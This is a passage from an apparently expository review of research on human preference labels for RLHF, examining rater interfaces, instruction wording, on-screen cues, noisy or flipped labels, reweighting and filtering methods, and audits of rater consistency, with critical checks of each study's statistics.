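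The p-value also reflects only the variation between people. The study used ten pairs of answers, and a 47-point change on a single pair would produce the same average gain. Another ten pairs could give quite a different result.

The gain was 6.4 points when Shi and colleagues excluded judgments with the highest certainty rating, leaving 138 participants. They conclude that the claims help most when raters are unsure. However, people rated their certainty after using each screen, and some commented that the claims had made them more confident. If the new screen moved some judgments into the top category, the remaining judgments from the two screens are not comparable.

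Shi and colleagues also simulated raters with a language model, and found that splitting the answers helped when the simulated raters chose erratically. This result may be an artifact of how the scores are calculated. The simulation multiplies the gap between two answers' scores by a consistency factor, β, then applies the Bradley-Terry formula. A whole answer gets one score between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues describe a split answer's score as the average of its claims' scores, but their printed formula adds them.

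If one answer deserves 0.8 and the other 0.6, and β is 1, the simulated rater comparing whole answers picks the better one 55% of the time. If each answer consists of ten claims with those same scores, the sums are 8 and 6, and the rater picks the better answer 88% of the time without judging anything more accurately.

Another 36 people used the full interface, a version without the links and a version without the grey shading, making three judgments with each. They rated the full version most useful. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full version, 65.7% without links and 63% without shading. Each version received 108 judgments, so the full version produced one more correct judgment than the version without links and four more than the version without shading. All three versions split the answers into claims, so the experiment didn't test whether splitting them helped.

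### Accuracy against a noisy reference

The *DxHF* study counted a choice as accurate if it matched the label in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, whose crowd workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. If the errors in those labels are unrelated to the participants' errors, the observed gain in accuracy, from 61.6% to 66.3%, understates the true gain. For example, if 80% of the reference labels are right, a participant with true accuracy a matches the reference with probability 0.2 + 0.6a. The true accuracies would then be 69% and 77%, a gain of about 8 points.

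With ten pairs, though, 80% accuracy means that two of the reference labels are wrong, and those errors may not average out. If the new screen led more people to the wrong answer on those two pairs, the study would count this as an improvement. Several experts could have carefully labeled all ten pairs, which would have given a much better reference.

Shi and colleagues removed pairs whose answers differed by more than 30 words, which reduced one likely source of shared error, a preference for longer answers. They also removed short answers and questions that required specialist knowledge, so the result may not extend to those.

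One participant warned that a rater who reads only the claims can miss the overall impression an answer makes. Shi and colleagues agree that the interface doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or coherence. If a project used it to collect overall preferences, raters might give more weight to facts and less to presentation. The labels would then measure something slightly different from overall preference, even if raters agreed more often.

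### Judging groups of clips at once

Raters who compare video clips of a robot usually see two at a time and can't choose which two. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead arranged all the sampled clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviour close together. The rater clicks on a branch to select a group of clips, selects a second group, removes any clips that don't belong, and decides which group is better.

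The software turns each verdict into several pairwise labels. Comparing a group of five clips with a group of three gives five labels, enough for every clip to appear at least once. The team also tried all 15 possible pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning trained a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right, once by giving feedback on groups and once on ordinary pairs, for 21 minutes each. They produced an average of 86.7% more pairwise labels with groups. Of the labels from groups, 10.8% contradicted the task's true reward, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs. The true reward came from the simulator, so it contained no rater errors.

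Group labels produced a better policy than pairwise labels in seven of the ten cases. If the two interfaces were equally good, about 17% of such studies would still favour group labels in at least seven of ten cases. The average reward was 1,043 with group labels and 648 with pairwise labels, but training results vary widely even with the same labelling method. In Kompatscher and colleagues' simulations with this robot, five runs with pairwise labels had a standard deviation of 471, which is more than the 395-point gap between the two interfaces. They acknowledge that they can't claim statistical significance.

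The 86.7% also overstates how much the raters contributed. As with InstructGPT's rankings, one misjudgment can make several labels wrong. In simulations that limited every method to the same number of labels, groups chosen by the software led to worse policies than pairs did. Groups chosen by a simulated rater that explored the clips did somewhat better than pairs, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. That rater used the clips' true rewards to select groups, which a person browsing the chart wouldn't know. The paper's largest claimed gain, a 69% higher reward, also comes from simulated raters of this kind, in simulations without the label limit.

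Participants rated the screen for comparing groups as more efficient and useful, but found comparing pairs easier. Even the person who trained the study's best policy described comparing groups as more cognitively demanding. All ten participants worked with reinforcement learning and had half an hour of training on the tools, so crowd workers might find the chart much harder to use.

### Six ways to record an opinion

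Another option is to change how raters enter their answers. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, a paper written in 2022 but published only in 2026, compared six methods:

- rate one result with a slider
- choose between two results, with ties allowed
- rate several results, each with its own slider
- rank several results without ties
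- rank several results with ties allowed
- place several results on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent", with ties and gaps allowed

Every version also had an "I don't know" option. The 360 participants either adjusted photo colours or steered software that summarised news articles, with 30 people for each combination of task and method. In each round, they judged one or more results, and an optimiser used their answers to choose settings for the next round. Participants could stop from the fifth round onwards, and the task ended after the twentieth.

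| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two beats one slider | Fewer rounds and less time per item |
| Judging several results beats judging one or two | No clear improvement in the optimised results |
| Ranking beats several sliders | No clear difference |
| Allowing ties beats forbidding them | No clear difference in the optimised results |
| Placing results on a scale beats the other ways of comparing results | Higher scores for photos, mixed evidence for summaries |

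Ou and colleagues recommend the scale and report that it beat every alternative on both tasks. Their results table supports this for photos. For summaries, the table shows no significant difference between the scale and several sliders or either kind of ranking, and the estimate even favours choosing between two summaries over using the scale.

The scores are either the participants' own ratings of the results or the optimiser's estimate of what participants liked, so they don't show how reliable the answers were. People may also simply choose higher numbers on a scale with named positions than on a bare slider. The software learned to write shorter summaries over the rounds, but by standard measures of word overlap, these did not get significantly closer to summaries written by people.

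The result about ties is more useful for collecting preference labels. On the summary task, people who couldn't enter a tie chose "I don't know" significantly more often than those who could. So if a form has no tie button, some raters will record ties as another answer, and a form without either option would force them to pick a winner. But the optimiser discarded both ties and "I don't know" answers, so the experiment can't show how useful ties would be to a reward model that learns from them.

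Another weakness in the comparison between sliders and rankings is that the slider versions used a different optimiser from the others, although Ou and colleagues ran benchmarks to check that the optimisers performed equally well. They also analysed only 360 of the 635 participants, after removing those who answered too quickly or failed other checks. If one method encouraged people to rush, this filter would have removed some of the evidence of this.

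### Wording and worked examples

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, an older experiment on instructions, Chiang and Lee (2022) asked crowd workers to mark the words in a text that support a given answer rather than give preference judgments. The task resembles marking progress on video because most words stay unmarked and the rater has to decide what is important enough to mark.

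The items were 100 film reviews, each shown with its verdict, and 100 multiple-choice questions, each shown with its correct answer. Three people marked every item under each of seven instructions. Four were vague requests for words or parts that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two more added four worked examples to a vague instruction, with either as few words as possible or whole phrases marked. Under the seventh, which was precise, people were to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer.

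| Instruction | Words marked in reviews | Words marked in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Four vague wordings | 29–38% | 30–43% |
| Vague, with examples marking few words | 36% | 33% |
| Vague, with examples marking whole phrases | 45% | 38% |
| Precise test | 21% | 20% |

On the film reviews, raters who had the precise test agreed with each other most (by Cohen's kappa) and marked the fewest words. Kappa tends to fall as marks become rarer, so the lower marking rate is unlikely to explain the higher agreement.

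The worked examples changed what raters marked but did not make them agree more. Raters shown examples with whole phrases marked went on to mark more words than those shown examples with short marks, as intended. But the short examples did not reduce marking, since raters who saw them marked 36% of the words in reviews, compared with 32% for raters given the same wording without examples.

Most of these findings did not hold for the multiple-choice questions, where agreement was generally higher. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because the questions were shorter and drew on common sense, which varies less between people than opinions about films do. A precise definition may help mainly where an instruction leaves a lot to interpretation.

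The more precise definition also changed the task. If a review calls a film brilliant, moving and funny, removing any one of those words leaves the verdict clear. A rater who follows the test literally therefore has little reason to mark any of them, although together they make up the whole verdict. A clearer definition can increase agreement between raters even if it fits the project's purpose less well.

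Worked examples did help in the *Uni-RLHF* driving test described earlier, where they came with explanations and a clear order of priority. Explanations may matter more than examples alone, but neither experiment tested the two separately. Kompatscher and colleagues also set priorities, telling their experts to judge movement to the right first and use height only to break near-ties. All the experts received the same rule, so its effect is unknown.

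Instructions can work only if raters read them. Chiang and Lee warned workers that they would reject any submission with no marked words. Even so, about 17% of the submissions for the multiple-choice questions were blank in a group whose members needed an approval rate above 80% on the crowdsourcing site. Chiang and Lee therefore compared instructions using workers they had selected by hand, and the effects may be smaller in a less attentive group.

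A video project could run a similar experiment at little cost by randomly assigning raters to two groups that mark the same 20 episodes. One group would mark "progress", while the other would mark the moment an object leaves its surface or comes to rest in the instructed place. Matching marks within a tolerance window would show which group's raters agreed more with each other, and comparing the marks with a reference set would show whether the stricter wording made raters miss other useful steps.

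### Cues that can answer for the rater

Some interfaces also show raters information that suggests an answer. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to open a window, using 400 comparisons from human raters. Five volunteers watched pairs of clips side by side, with each clip's cumulative reward displayed above it as a "soft reference". The researchers asked them to avoid ties.

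With these labels, the team's method learned faster than an established one. But Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues don't report having any raters judge the clips without the numbers, so the effect of the numbers on the labels is unknown. When two clips look equally good and the rater is supposed to avoid a tie, the easiest choice is the clip with the higher number.

The risk of showing raters a reward value depends on where the value comes from. If it is the task's true reward, raters who copy it will give correct labels, but the experiment then provides little evidence about human judgment. Most projects that need human labels have no true reward to display. They could show only a reward model's estimate, and raters who copied it would add the model's mistakes to its training data.

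Copying a number shown on the screen can also raise raters' agreement while lowering their accuracy. Suppose two raters are each right on 80% of pairs and make independent mistakes, so they agree 68% of the time. The project then adds a number to the screen, and both raters follow it on the 40% of pairs they find hardest. If the number is right on only 60% of those pairs, and the raters are still 80% accurate on the rest, their overall accuracy falls to 72%. Their agreement rises to 81% because they always give the same answer when they copy.

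Kompatscher and colleagues left predicted rewards off their screen to avoid influencing raters, but their chart contains other cues. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, on which several reward models disagree. These lines affect what the rater looks at but don't favour either side. Coloured lines show which clips the rater preferred earlier, which helps raters avoid repeating a comparison but might also encourage them to stick with an earlier mistake.

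The grey shading in *DxHF* also cues raters to read certain claims first. It is based on a score for relevance to the conversation, not truth. If a user asks how to remove a stain, a warning not to mix two cleaning products might appear in pale grey because it doesn't help with the stain. Every rater would see the same shading, so many could overlook the same warning.

When raters mark events on video, a tool could take them straight to the moments where a model has detected a likely event. This could help people who scrub too fast to notice a drop. But if the model detects the pickup and misses the drop, raters who rely on it may miss the drop too. Nie and colleagues avoided this in *Event2Reward* by hiding the model's proposals from their raters.

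A team that wants to keep such a cue can measure how much raters copy it by hiding it on a random share of items and comparing the answers. The team can also attach a wrong cue to a few check items whose answers are certain. If raters choose the wrong answer more often when the cue suggests it than when there is no cue, some of them are copying the cue.

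## Experiments that train on noisy, filtered or weighted labels

Better interfaces and instructions can make raters agree more often, and project teams usually assume that this will also improve the trained system. To test this, researchers have to train systems on labels of different quality and compare the results.

### Fifty raters for every pair of clips

Metcalf and colleagues at Apple ran such a test with a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to stand, walk or run. Ten times during training, they selected 200 pairs of clips for each task and had 50 people judge each pair. Raters could choose either clip, call them equal or say they couldn't tell. The most common answer became the pair's label, and each round added 100 labelled pairs to the reward model's training data. In all, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 answers.

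Other policies learned from synthetic labels, which a program generated by choosing the clip with the higher total reward under the task's true reward function. The table gives each policy's performance as a share of that achieved by a policy trained directly on the true reward.

| Task | People, up to the last round | Synthetic, up to the last round | People, afterwards | Synthetic, afterwards |
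|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The two kinds of label worked equally well until the last round of feedback, at step 190,000. Training then continued for 310,000 steps without new labels, and the policies trained on human labels fell behind on all three tasks. They hardly improved on "stand".

Random mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap. If each rater picked the better clip only 70% of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority vote of 50 raters would be right on more than 99% of pairs. More likely, raters saw no difference between clips whose true rewards differed, or they shared a preference that the true reward didn't reflect.

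### Better early, worse late

The first round is the cleanest comparison, because the people and the program labelled the same clips. After 20,000 more training steps, the human labels had produced a better policy than the synthetic labels on every task (0.66 against 0.54 on "stand", 0.87 against 0.69 on "walk" and 1.01 against 0.96 on "run"). Yet the people agreed poorly with each other (Fleiss' kappa was about 0.1), and their majority labels matched the synthetic ones on only 58% to 75% of pairs.

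Metcalf and colleagues think ties gave people the advantage. At this stage the robot mostly flails, so many pairs contain two equally bad clips. People often labeled these pairs equal, which teaches the reward model to give both clips similar scores. The program always picked a winner, even when the difference was trivial. The researchers didn't test this explanation by removing the ties.

They conclude that judging becomes harder as the robot's behaviour approaches the target. Early on, one clip might show the robot on its back and the other show it half upright. Later, both might show it standing, differing only by a slight lean. The program can still score the two clips differently because it adds up the reward at every step, but a viewer may not notice the difference.

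The agreement figures don't fully fit this explanation. Kappa rose to 0.45 by the last round, and Metcalf and colleagues also suggest that choosing became easier, perhaps because more pairs contained one clearly better clip. The "stand" task had by far the largest gap in performance, even though raters agreed strongly on most of its later pairs and their labels matched the synthetic ones slightly more often towards the end.

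Raters can agree on labels that don't reflect the true reward. In one example, a robot trained from human labels to walk learned to run instead, with both feet off the ground. If most raters preferred the livelier gait, their labels would have been consistent but wrong for the task. The reward models also scored 310,000 steps of behaviour that nobody had judged, so small label errors may have mattered more after the feedback stopped.

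### Keeping only the pairs on which people agree

Fifty people had judged every pair, so Metcalf and colleagues could also filter the labels by agreement. With data from the first round, they trained policies on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
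| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Choosing the pairs with the highest agreement was worse than choosing at random on two tasks and slightly better on the third, where the difference was within the normal variation between runs. This was a weak test of the filter, because only about 30 pairs reached even moderate agreement, so most pairs in the "highest agreement" set were ones on which people disagreed. Only 173 pairs had usable labels, so the highest and lowest sets also shared 27 pairs. A filter might work better in later rounds, when agreement was higher.

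Gooding and Mansoor (2023) ran a similar experiment on text in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used comparisons that several raters had labelled in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. In one pair, all 22 raters preferred the same summary, while in another they split 11 to 11. The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced range of agreement, and a random selection.

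The reward model trained on the balanced range was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, with the model trained on the random selection close behind. The model trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. When Gooding and Mansoor used the reward models to train a small summariser, the balanced set again gave the best results and the lowest-agreement set the worst, measured by word overlap with reference summaries.

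They suggest that raters agree when one summary is obviously better, so a model trained only on such pairs may learn to spot obvious faults and little else. Their comparison with expert ratings of news summaries partly supports this. The table shows how closely each reward model's ranking matched the experts', where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
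|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The balanced range did better than the highest-agreement set on coherence and relevance, but much worse on factual consistency. Averaged over the four qualities, both scored 0.57, and the random selection scored highest at 0.63. Gooding and Mansoor trained only one reward model on each set, so some of these differences may come from chance. Their held-out comparisons were also a random sample, which favours training sets with a similar mix of easy and hard pairs.

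More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the scores of reward models and language-model judges with human ratings of answers to open-ended questions, using 25 human labels per answer for some of the tests. The models' scores correlated much less with human ratings both where people disagreed and where answers were of similar quality. The paper's hypothesis is that models learn mostly from examples with high agreement. But part of the drop would occur with any judge, because when answers have almost the same average rating, a small error can change their order and lower the correlation even if the judge is no less accurate.

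Neither experiment supports keeping only unanimous labels, but labels with very low agreement made poor training data in both. When raters split 11 to 11, choosing one side as the label is little better than choosing at random.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can also study unreliable labels by deliberately adding errors to good ones. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed randomly chosen labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models on the results. Accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were reversed. With 30% reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

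Those percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing is right half the time. A model that drops from 70% to 63% accuracy has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps only 79%, it drops to 55% and loses about three-quarters of that advantage. The 79% came from Meta's open language model Llama 2 7B, trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. The chat version of the same model kept 93%, but it had learned from part of that dataset before the experiment.

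As the share of reversed labels rose, the reward models also became less confident, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50%, as the flip formula in the section on theory predicts. At a flip rate of 30%, a 90% preference becomes 66%, so the better answer still wins, but by less. Accuracy depends only on which answer wins, but policy training also depends on the size of the scores, because projects usually subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from its starting point. If the scores shrink and nobody rescales them, the penalty has more weight relative to them and the policy learns less from the reward model.

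Accuracy may have held up partly because the dataset was large. By the same theory, labels with 30% flipped carry only about as much information as a sixth as many clean ones. But Shen and colleagues found that training on 10,000 examples or a tenth of a dataset often did about as well on a general benchmark as training on all of it. A dataset with that many spare labels can lose most of its information with little effect, but a robot project with 1,000 comparisons may not have any to spare.

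### Why random flips are a mild test

Real rater errors tend to follow patterns, and patterned errors can do far more harm than the same number of random ones. Suppose the worse answer is longer in half of all pairs. If 30% of labels flip at random, the better answer still wins 70% of the time, whether it is the longer or the shorter one. If raters instead mislabel 60% of the pairs where the worse answer is longer and make no other mistakes, the overall error rate is still 30%, but the longer answer wins 80% of the recorded comparisons. A reward model that always prefers the longer answer will then match 80% of the labels but pick the better answer only half the time.

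An ordinary accuracy test would miss this failure if the same raters labelled the test set, because those labels would also reflect their preference for length. The model that favours length would score 80%, while a model that always recognises the better answer would score 70%. Experiments with injected flips avoid this problem only because the researchers know which labels they changed.

Injected flips also add to any errors already in the dataset. If raters had reversed 20% of the labels, flipping another 30% at random would bring the total to 38%. Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's dataset started with more noise than the others, because confidence dropped sooner in models trained on it.

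### Estimated noise rates

Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels which conflict with a model's predictions.

| Dataset | What it records | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm, rated by people and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, rated by people from 0 to 4 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall quality, rated by a language model from 1 to 10 | 6.1% |
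| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset) | Choices between two chatbot replies | 39.0% |
| SHP | Preferences between Reddit responses | 47.8% |

These figures are counts of conflicts between labels and a model, either of which may be wrong. As the first section showed, even a perfect reward model disagrees with 27% of labels on pairs that differ by one point. A weak model will flag more of the correct labels, while a model that has learned the raters' shared bias will flag none of the labels that reflect it. A low figure for a dataset labelled by a language model could just mean that the labels are predictable.

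The estimates also depend heavily on the method. The ten reward models in Wang and colleagues' study contradicted about 25% of the training labels in Anthropic's dataset, compared with Cleanlab's 39%. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the crowd workers about 37% of the time, but that figure includes the researchers' own mistakes and differences of opinion.

The kind of label may explain much of the contrast in the table. All three low figures come from datasets in which each response has its own rating, and both high figures come from datasets of comparisons. Pan and colleagues' method treats each response separately. If they prepared the comparison datasets the same way, a "rejected" response would count as bad even when it was an excellent answer that lost to a slightly better one. If a model correctly scored that response as good, its score would contradict the label even though the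 rater had made no mistake.

SHP's 48% is especially hard to interpret as an error rate. If raters had reversed 48% of the labels at random, the dataset would contain almost no information about which response was better.

### Soft labels from preference strength

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, tried to repair Anthropic's dataset as well as estimate its noise. They scored every pair of responses with their ten reward models and defined the pair's preference strength as the chosen response's average score minus the rejected response's. They sorted the pairs by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data.

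Models trained on the weakest fifth of the pairs did worse than guessing on held-out labels. Those trained on the next fifth were right about half the time, and the rest did better than guessing. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in the weakest fifth, those pairs became about as useful as ordinary data. This suggests that many of the labels were backwards, at least by the standard of the other labels. It doesn't show why, because sorting would put random slips and systematic errors in the same group.

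The strongest tenth wasn't the best training data either, because a model trained on it alone quickly fitted its training labels and then did worse on new ones. This is much what Gooding and Mansoor's argument about obvious pairs implies.

To use all the data, Wang and colleagues replaced each label with a probability, called a soft label. With μ for a pair's preference strength, d for the new model's score gap and σ for the logistic function, the loss is:

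−σ(μ) ln σ(d) − (1 − σ(μ)) ln(1 − σ(d))

The loss is lowest when d equals μ, so the new model learns to reproduce the average gap of the ten old models. In the earlier example, the rater preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of study advice. The ten models gave this pair a strength of −5.86, and the resulting soft label of 0.003 effectively reverses the rater's choice. In another pair, both replies asked the user a question about running. Its strength was close to zero and its soft label was 0.5, so it is treated as a tie.

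Reversing the original label would not change this loss, because μ and d would both change sign. The rater's choice affects the new model only through the ten models trained on it. If a bias was common enough for all ten to learn, the soft labels will preserve it, and they may override the label of a careful rater who didn't share it.

GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting chatbot with one trained in the usual way, on 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. The new chatbot won 69 comparisons and lost 7 on harmful prompts. On helpful prompts it won 24 and lost 16, a difference that could easily be chance. Reversing some of the most doubtful labels without soft labels did almost as well on harmful prompts, with 66 wins and 10 losses. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended questions, the score rose from 5.82 to 6.32 with soft labels and to 6.22 with reversed labels alone.

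Some of the gain from soft labels may come from averaging ten models, since the ordinary reward model did not benefit from that averaging. The new chatbot's answers were also 14% longer on another benchmark, and automatic judges can favour longer answers.

### Leaving out labels that don't fit

Pan and colleagues' own remedy, from May 2026, is the method mentioned in the section on theory, which leaves out labels that conflict with those on similar items. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Here the collections are the recorded labels and the reward model's predictions, and the cost of matching a label to a prediction is:

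cost = squared distance between the two responses + loss of the prediction against the label

The distance is small when the responses have similar meanings. Suppose a rater fails a good answer, while the model gives similar answers a 90% chance of passing. Matching the fail to one of those predictions adds a loss of 2.3, compared with 0.1 for a pass. Matching it to a bad answer avoids that loss but adds a large distance. Either way, the sum of loss and distance is high. Ordinary optimal transport must match every label, but this version matches only a chosen share of the data, such as 80%, and leaves out the labels with the highest sums.

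Pan and colleagues use Cleanlab's estimate to set the share of labels the method discards, so any error in the estimate changes that share. On Anthropic's dataset, the method would discard 39% of the labels.

To test the method, they flipped 20% of the training labels in the three rated datasets and measured the error on untouched test labels. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced mean squared error by 24% on HelpSteer, 11% on UltraFeedback and 36% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best existing method for noisy labels reduced it by 20%, 10% and 30%.

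They also trained chatbots with the resulting reward models and had another language model judge the safety of their answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on one set of attempts to elicit harmful answers, from 0.217 to 0.268 on a second, and from 0.658 to 0.684 on a third. The gains with a Llama 2 model were similar or smaller.

Pan and colleagues chose the three datasets for their low estimated noise, so that they could inject errors into labels they trusted. The results therefore concern artificial errors, and they didn't test the method on the two datasets they estimated to be the noisiest. They describe the injected errors with two flip rates, one for positive labels and one for negative, although they argue that real errors depend on the individual item.

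### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Huang and colleagues' method, from July 2026, uses information that the other two ignore, which is who gave each label. They fit the Dawid-Skene model from the section on theory with three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or a tie. Each rater's reliability score comes from the resulting confusion matrix:

reliability = (share right when A is better + share right for ties + share right when B is better) / 3

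Because ties count for a third of the score, a rater who always recognises the better response but never calls a tie scores 0.67. The average on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, was 0.65. Some of the lowest scores came from raters who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. The model has no term for difficulty, so it can't fully separate a poor rater from a hard assignment, although Huang and colleagues say the scores don't penalise raters for labelling difficult pairs.

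The method uses the estimates in two ways. It first replaces the average vote with the most probable true answer and drops the pairs it classifies as ties. On MultiPref, the replacement raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, leaving about 7,400 pairs for training instead of 9,200.

It then weights the remaining pairs by how strongly reliable raters agree. Let P be the share of votes for A, with each vote weighted by the rater's reliability and ties left out. The weight is:

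- s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)
- weight = ½ (1 + tanh(s / λ))

Here s is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote, and λ sets how quickly the weight rises. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable raters, a three-to-two split has a weight of 0.51, a four-to-one split 0.64 and a unanimous vote 0.88. The weight is never below one half for any λ, so a unanimous pair counts at most twice as much as an evenly split one.

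Huang and colleagues tested the method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They measured how often automatic judges preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model.

| Training of Llama 3 8B on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
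| Leaving out pairs with the least confident raters | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Reliability estimates without weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full method | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Estimating the true answers accounts for more than half of the gain on both tests. Leaving out pairs that the raters were unsure about helped less, and it slightly lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 before adjusting for length. This fits the older finding that simple filters help only a little. The full method discards many disputed pairs and still does better, which suggests that the choice of pairs to discard matters more than the number.

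The gains varied across models and training methods. The largest gain on MultiPref was for Qwen2.5-7B trained with SimPO, where the unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 69% to 85%. In a few other combinations, the score fell slightly.

Results on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, are harder to interpret. The dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list in place of the rater's identity, and "rater 1" may be several people. Training Llama 3 on this dataset with SimPO cut its unadjusted win rate from 32% to 12%. With the reliability method, the win rate was 26%, still lower than before training.

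### When disagreement is part of the answer

All three remedies treat a label that departs from the pattern as less trustworthy. That is reasonable when the rater made a mistake, but it can also remove a real difference in values. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) therefore compares ways of combining labels, from consensus to preserving disagreement, along with rating formats and training methods. The study trains models on feedback from different demographic groups and examines whose values the models reflect. It builds on Kraus and Kroll's (2025) argument that projects should preserve disagreement on questions of personal values.

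The question format and the method of combining labels can change the training target even when the raters' opinions stay the same. Suppose ten people judge a joke, and six find it slightly acceptable while four find it very offensive. With a yes/no question and a majority vote, the joke is labelled acceptable, and training pushes the model towards predicting "acceptable" with certainty. If the project keeps all ten answers, training pushes the model towards a 60% probability of "acceptable". On a scale from −2 to 2, the six would answer 1 and the four would answer −2, for an average of −0.2, so the joke would count as slightly unacceptable.

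## Audits of whether raters' answers are stable

Weighting labels by agreement assumes that each rater had a judgment to record. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this in two public datasets by looking for people who had scored the same or nearly the same item more than once. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100.

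One audit of PluriHarms and PRISM used a language model to find similar prompts and counted a pair as inconsistent if one rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 36% of pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM, the main results give 20% of 683 pairs, but a robustness check with the same thresholds gives 55% of 43,933 pairs, so the rate depends on which pairs are counted.

### Settled, constructed and absent preferences

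Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers by how much they reveal about the rater's values. Raters with a settled preference give the same answer a week later and when the question is reworded. Others may construct an answer on the spot from whatever stands out. A constructed answer carries some information because the considerations behind it are real, but rewording the question can change it. Answers given without any preference, mentioned in the first section, carry no information about values. The last group contains answers from raters who misread the task.

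An audit of PRISM examined 44 cases in which a rater had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. It attributed 25 to the rater having no preference, 14 to the rater forming one while rating, four to confusion and one to a real but unsettled view. One rater scored a standard friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

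These counts cover only answers already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show how common absent preferences are. The researchers also sorted the answers using their own view of what people could care about. They classed all 18 cases of greetings and other small talk as absent preferences, which is almost guaranteed if small talk counts as giving no basis for a preference. An inconsistent answer caused by a misclick would look the same as one caused by an absent preference.

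PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers compared scores for requests that one of them had judged equivalent. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across three such pairs of requests, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. But the requests may not be equivalent. In another of the pairs, a rater could reasonably find the second request more dangerous, because it asks for "detailed steps", while the first asks how a security researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them".

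### What filtering the raters did

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points, but the detailed results support smaller effects. The 13.19-point figure is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent raters. If each group has half the raters, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

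To get majority labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28 (18.7%), so the headline figure may combine both comparisons.

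The choice of prompts also makes reversals more likely. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) aimed to take 64% of the prompts in *PluriHarms* from the middle three of 11 levels of intended harm, where a small shift in opinion changes the majority. A dataset with more clear-cut prompts would probably have fewer reversals.

A bigger problem is that the filter measures inconsistency across prompts on the same theme, not across repeated items. It groups prompts into themes such as child harm, then divides the variance of a rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected from random sets of the same rater's scores. A low ratio counts as consistent. But one theme can include both mild and severe requests, so a rater who scores every request involving children at about 90 gets a lower ratio than one who scores a question about school records differently from a request for ways to win a child's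 trust online. The second rater may be reading more carefully.

This could partly explain why the raters with low ratios were also the strictest (the correlation between the ratio and the mean harm rating was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on this ratio would improve a reward model.

### Asking again after a delay

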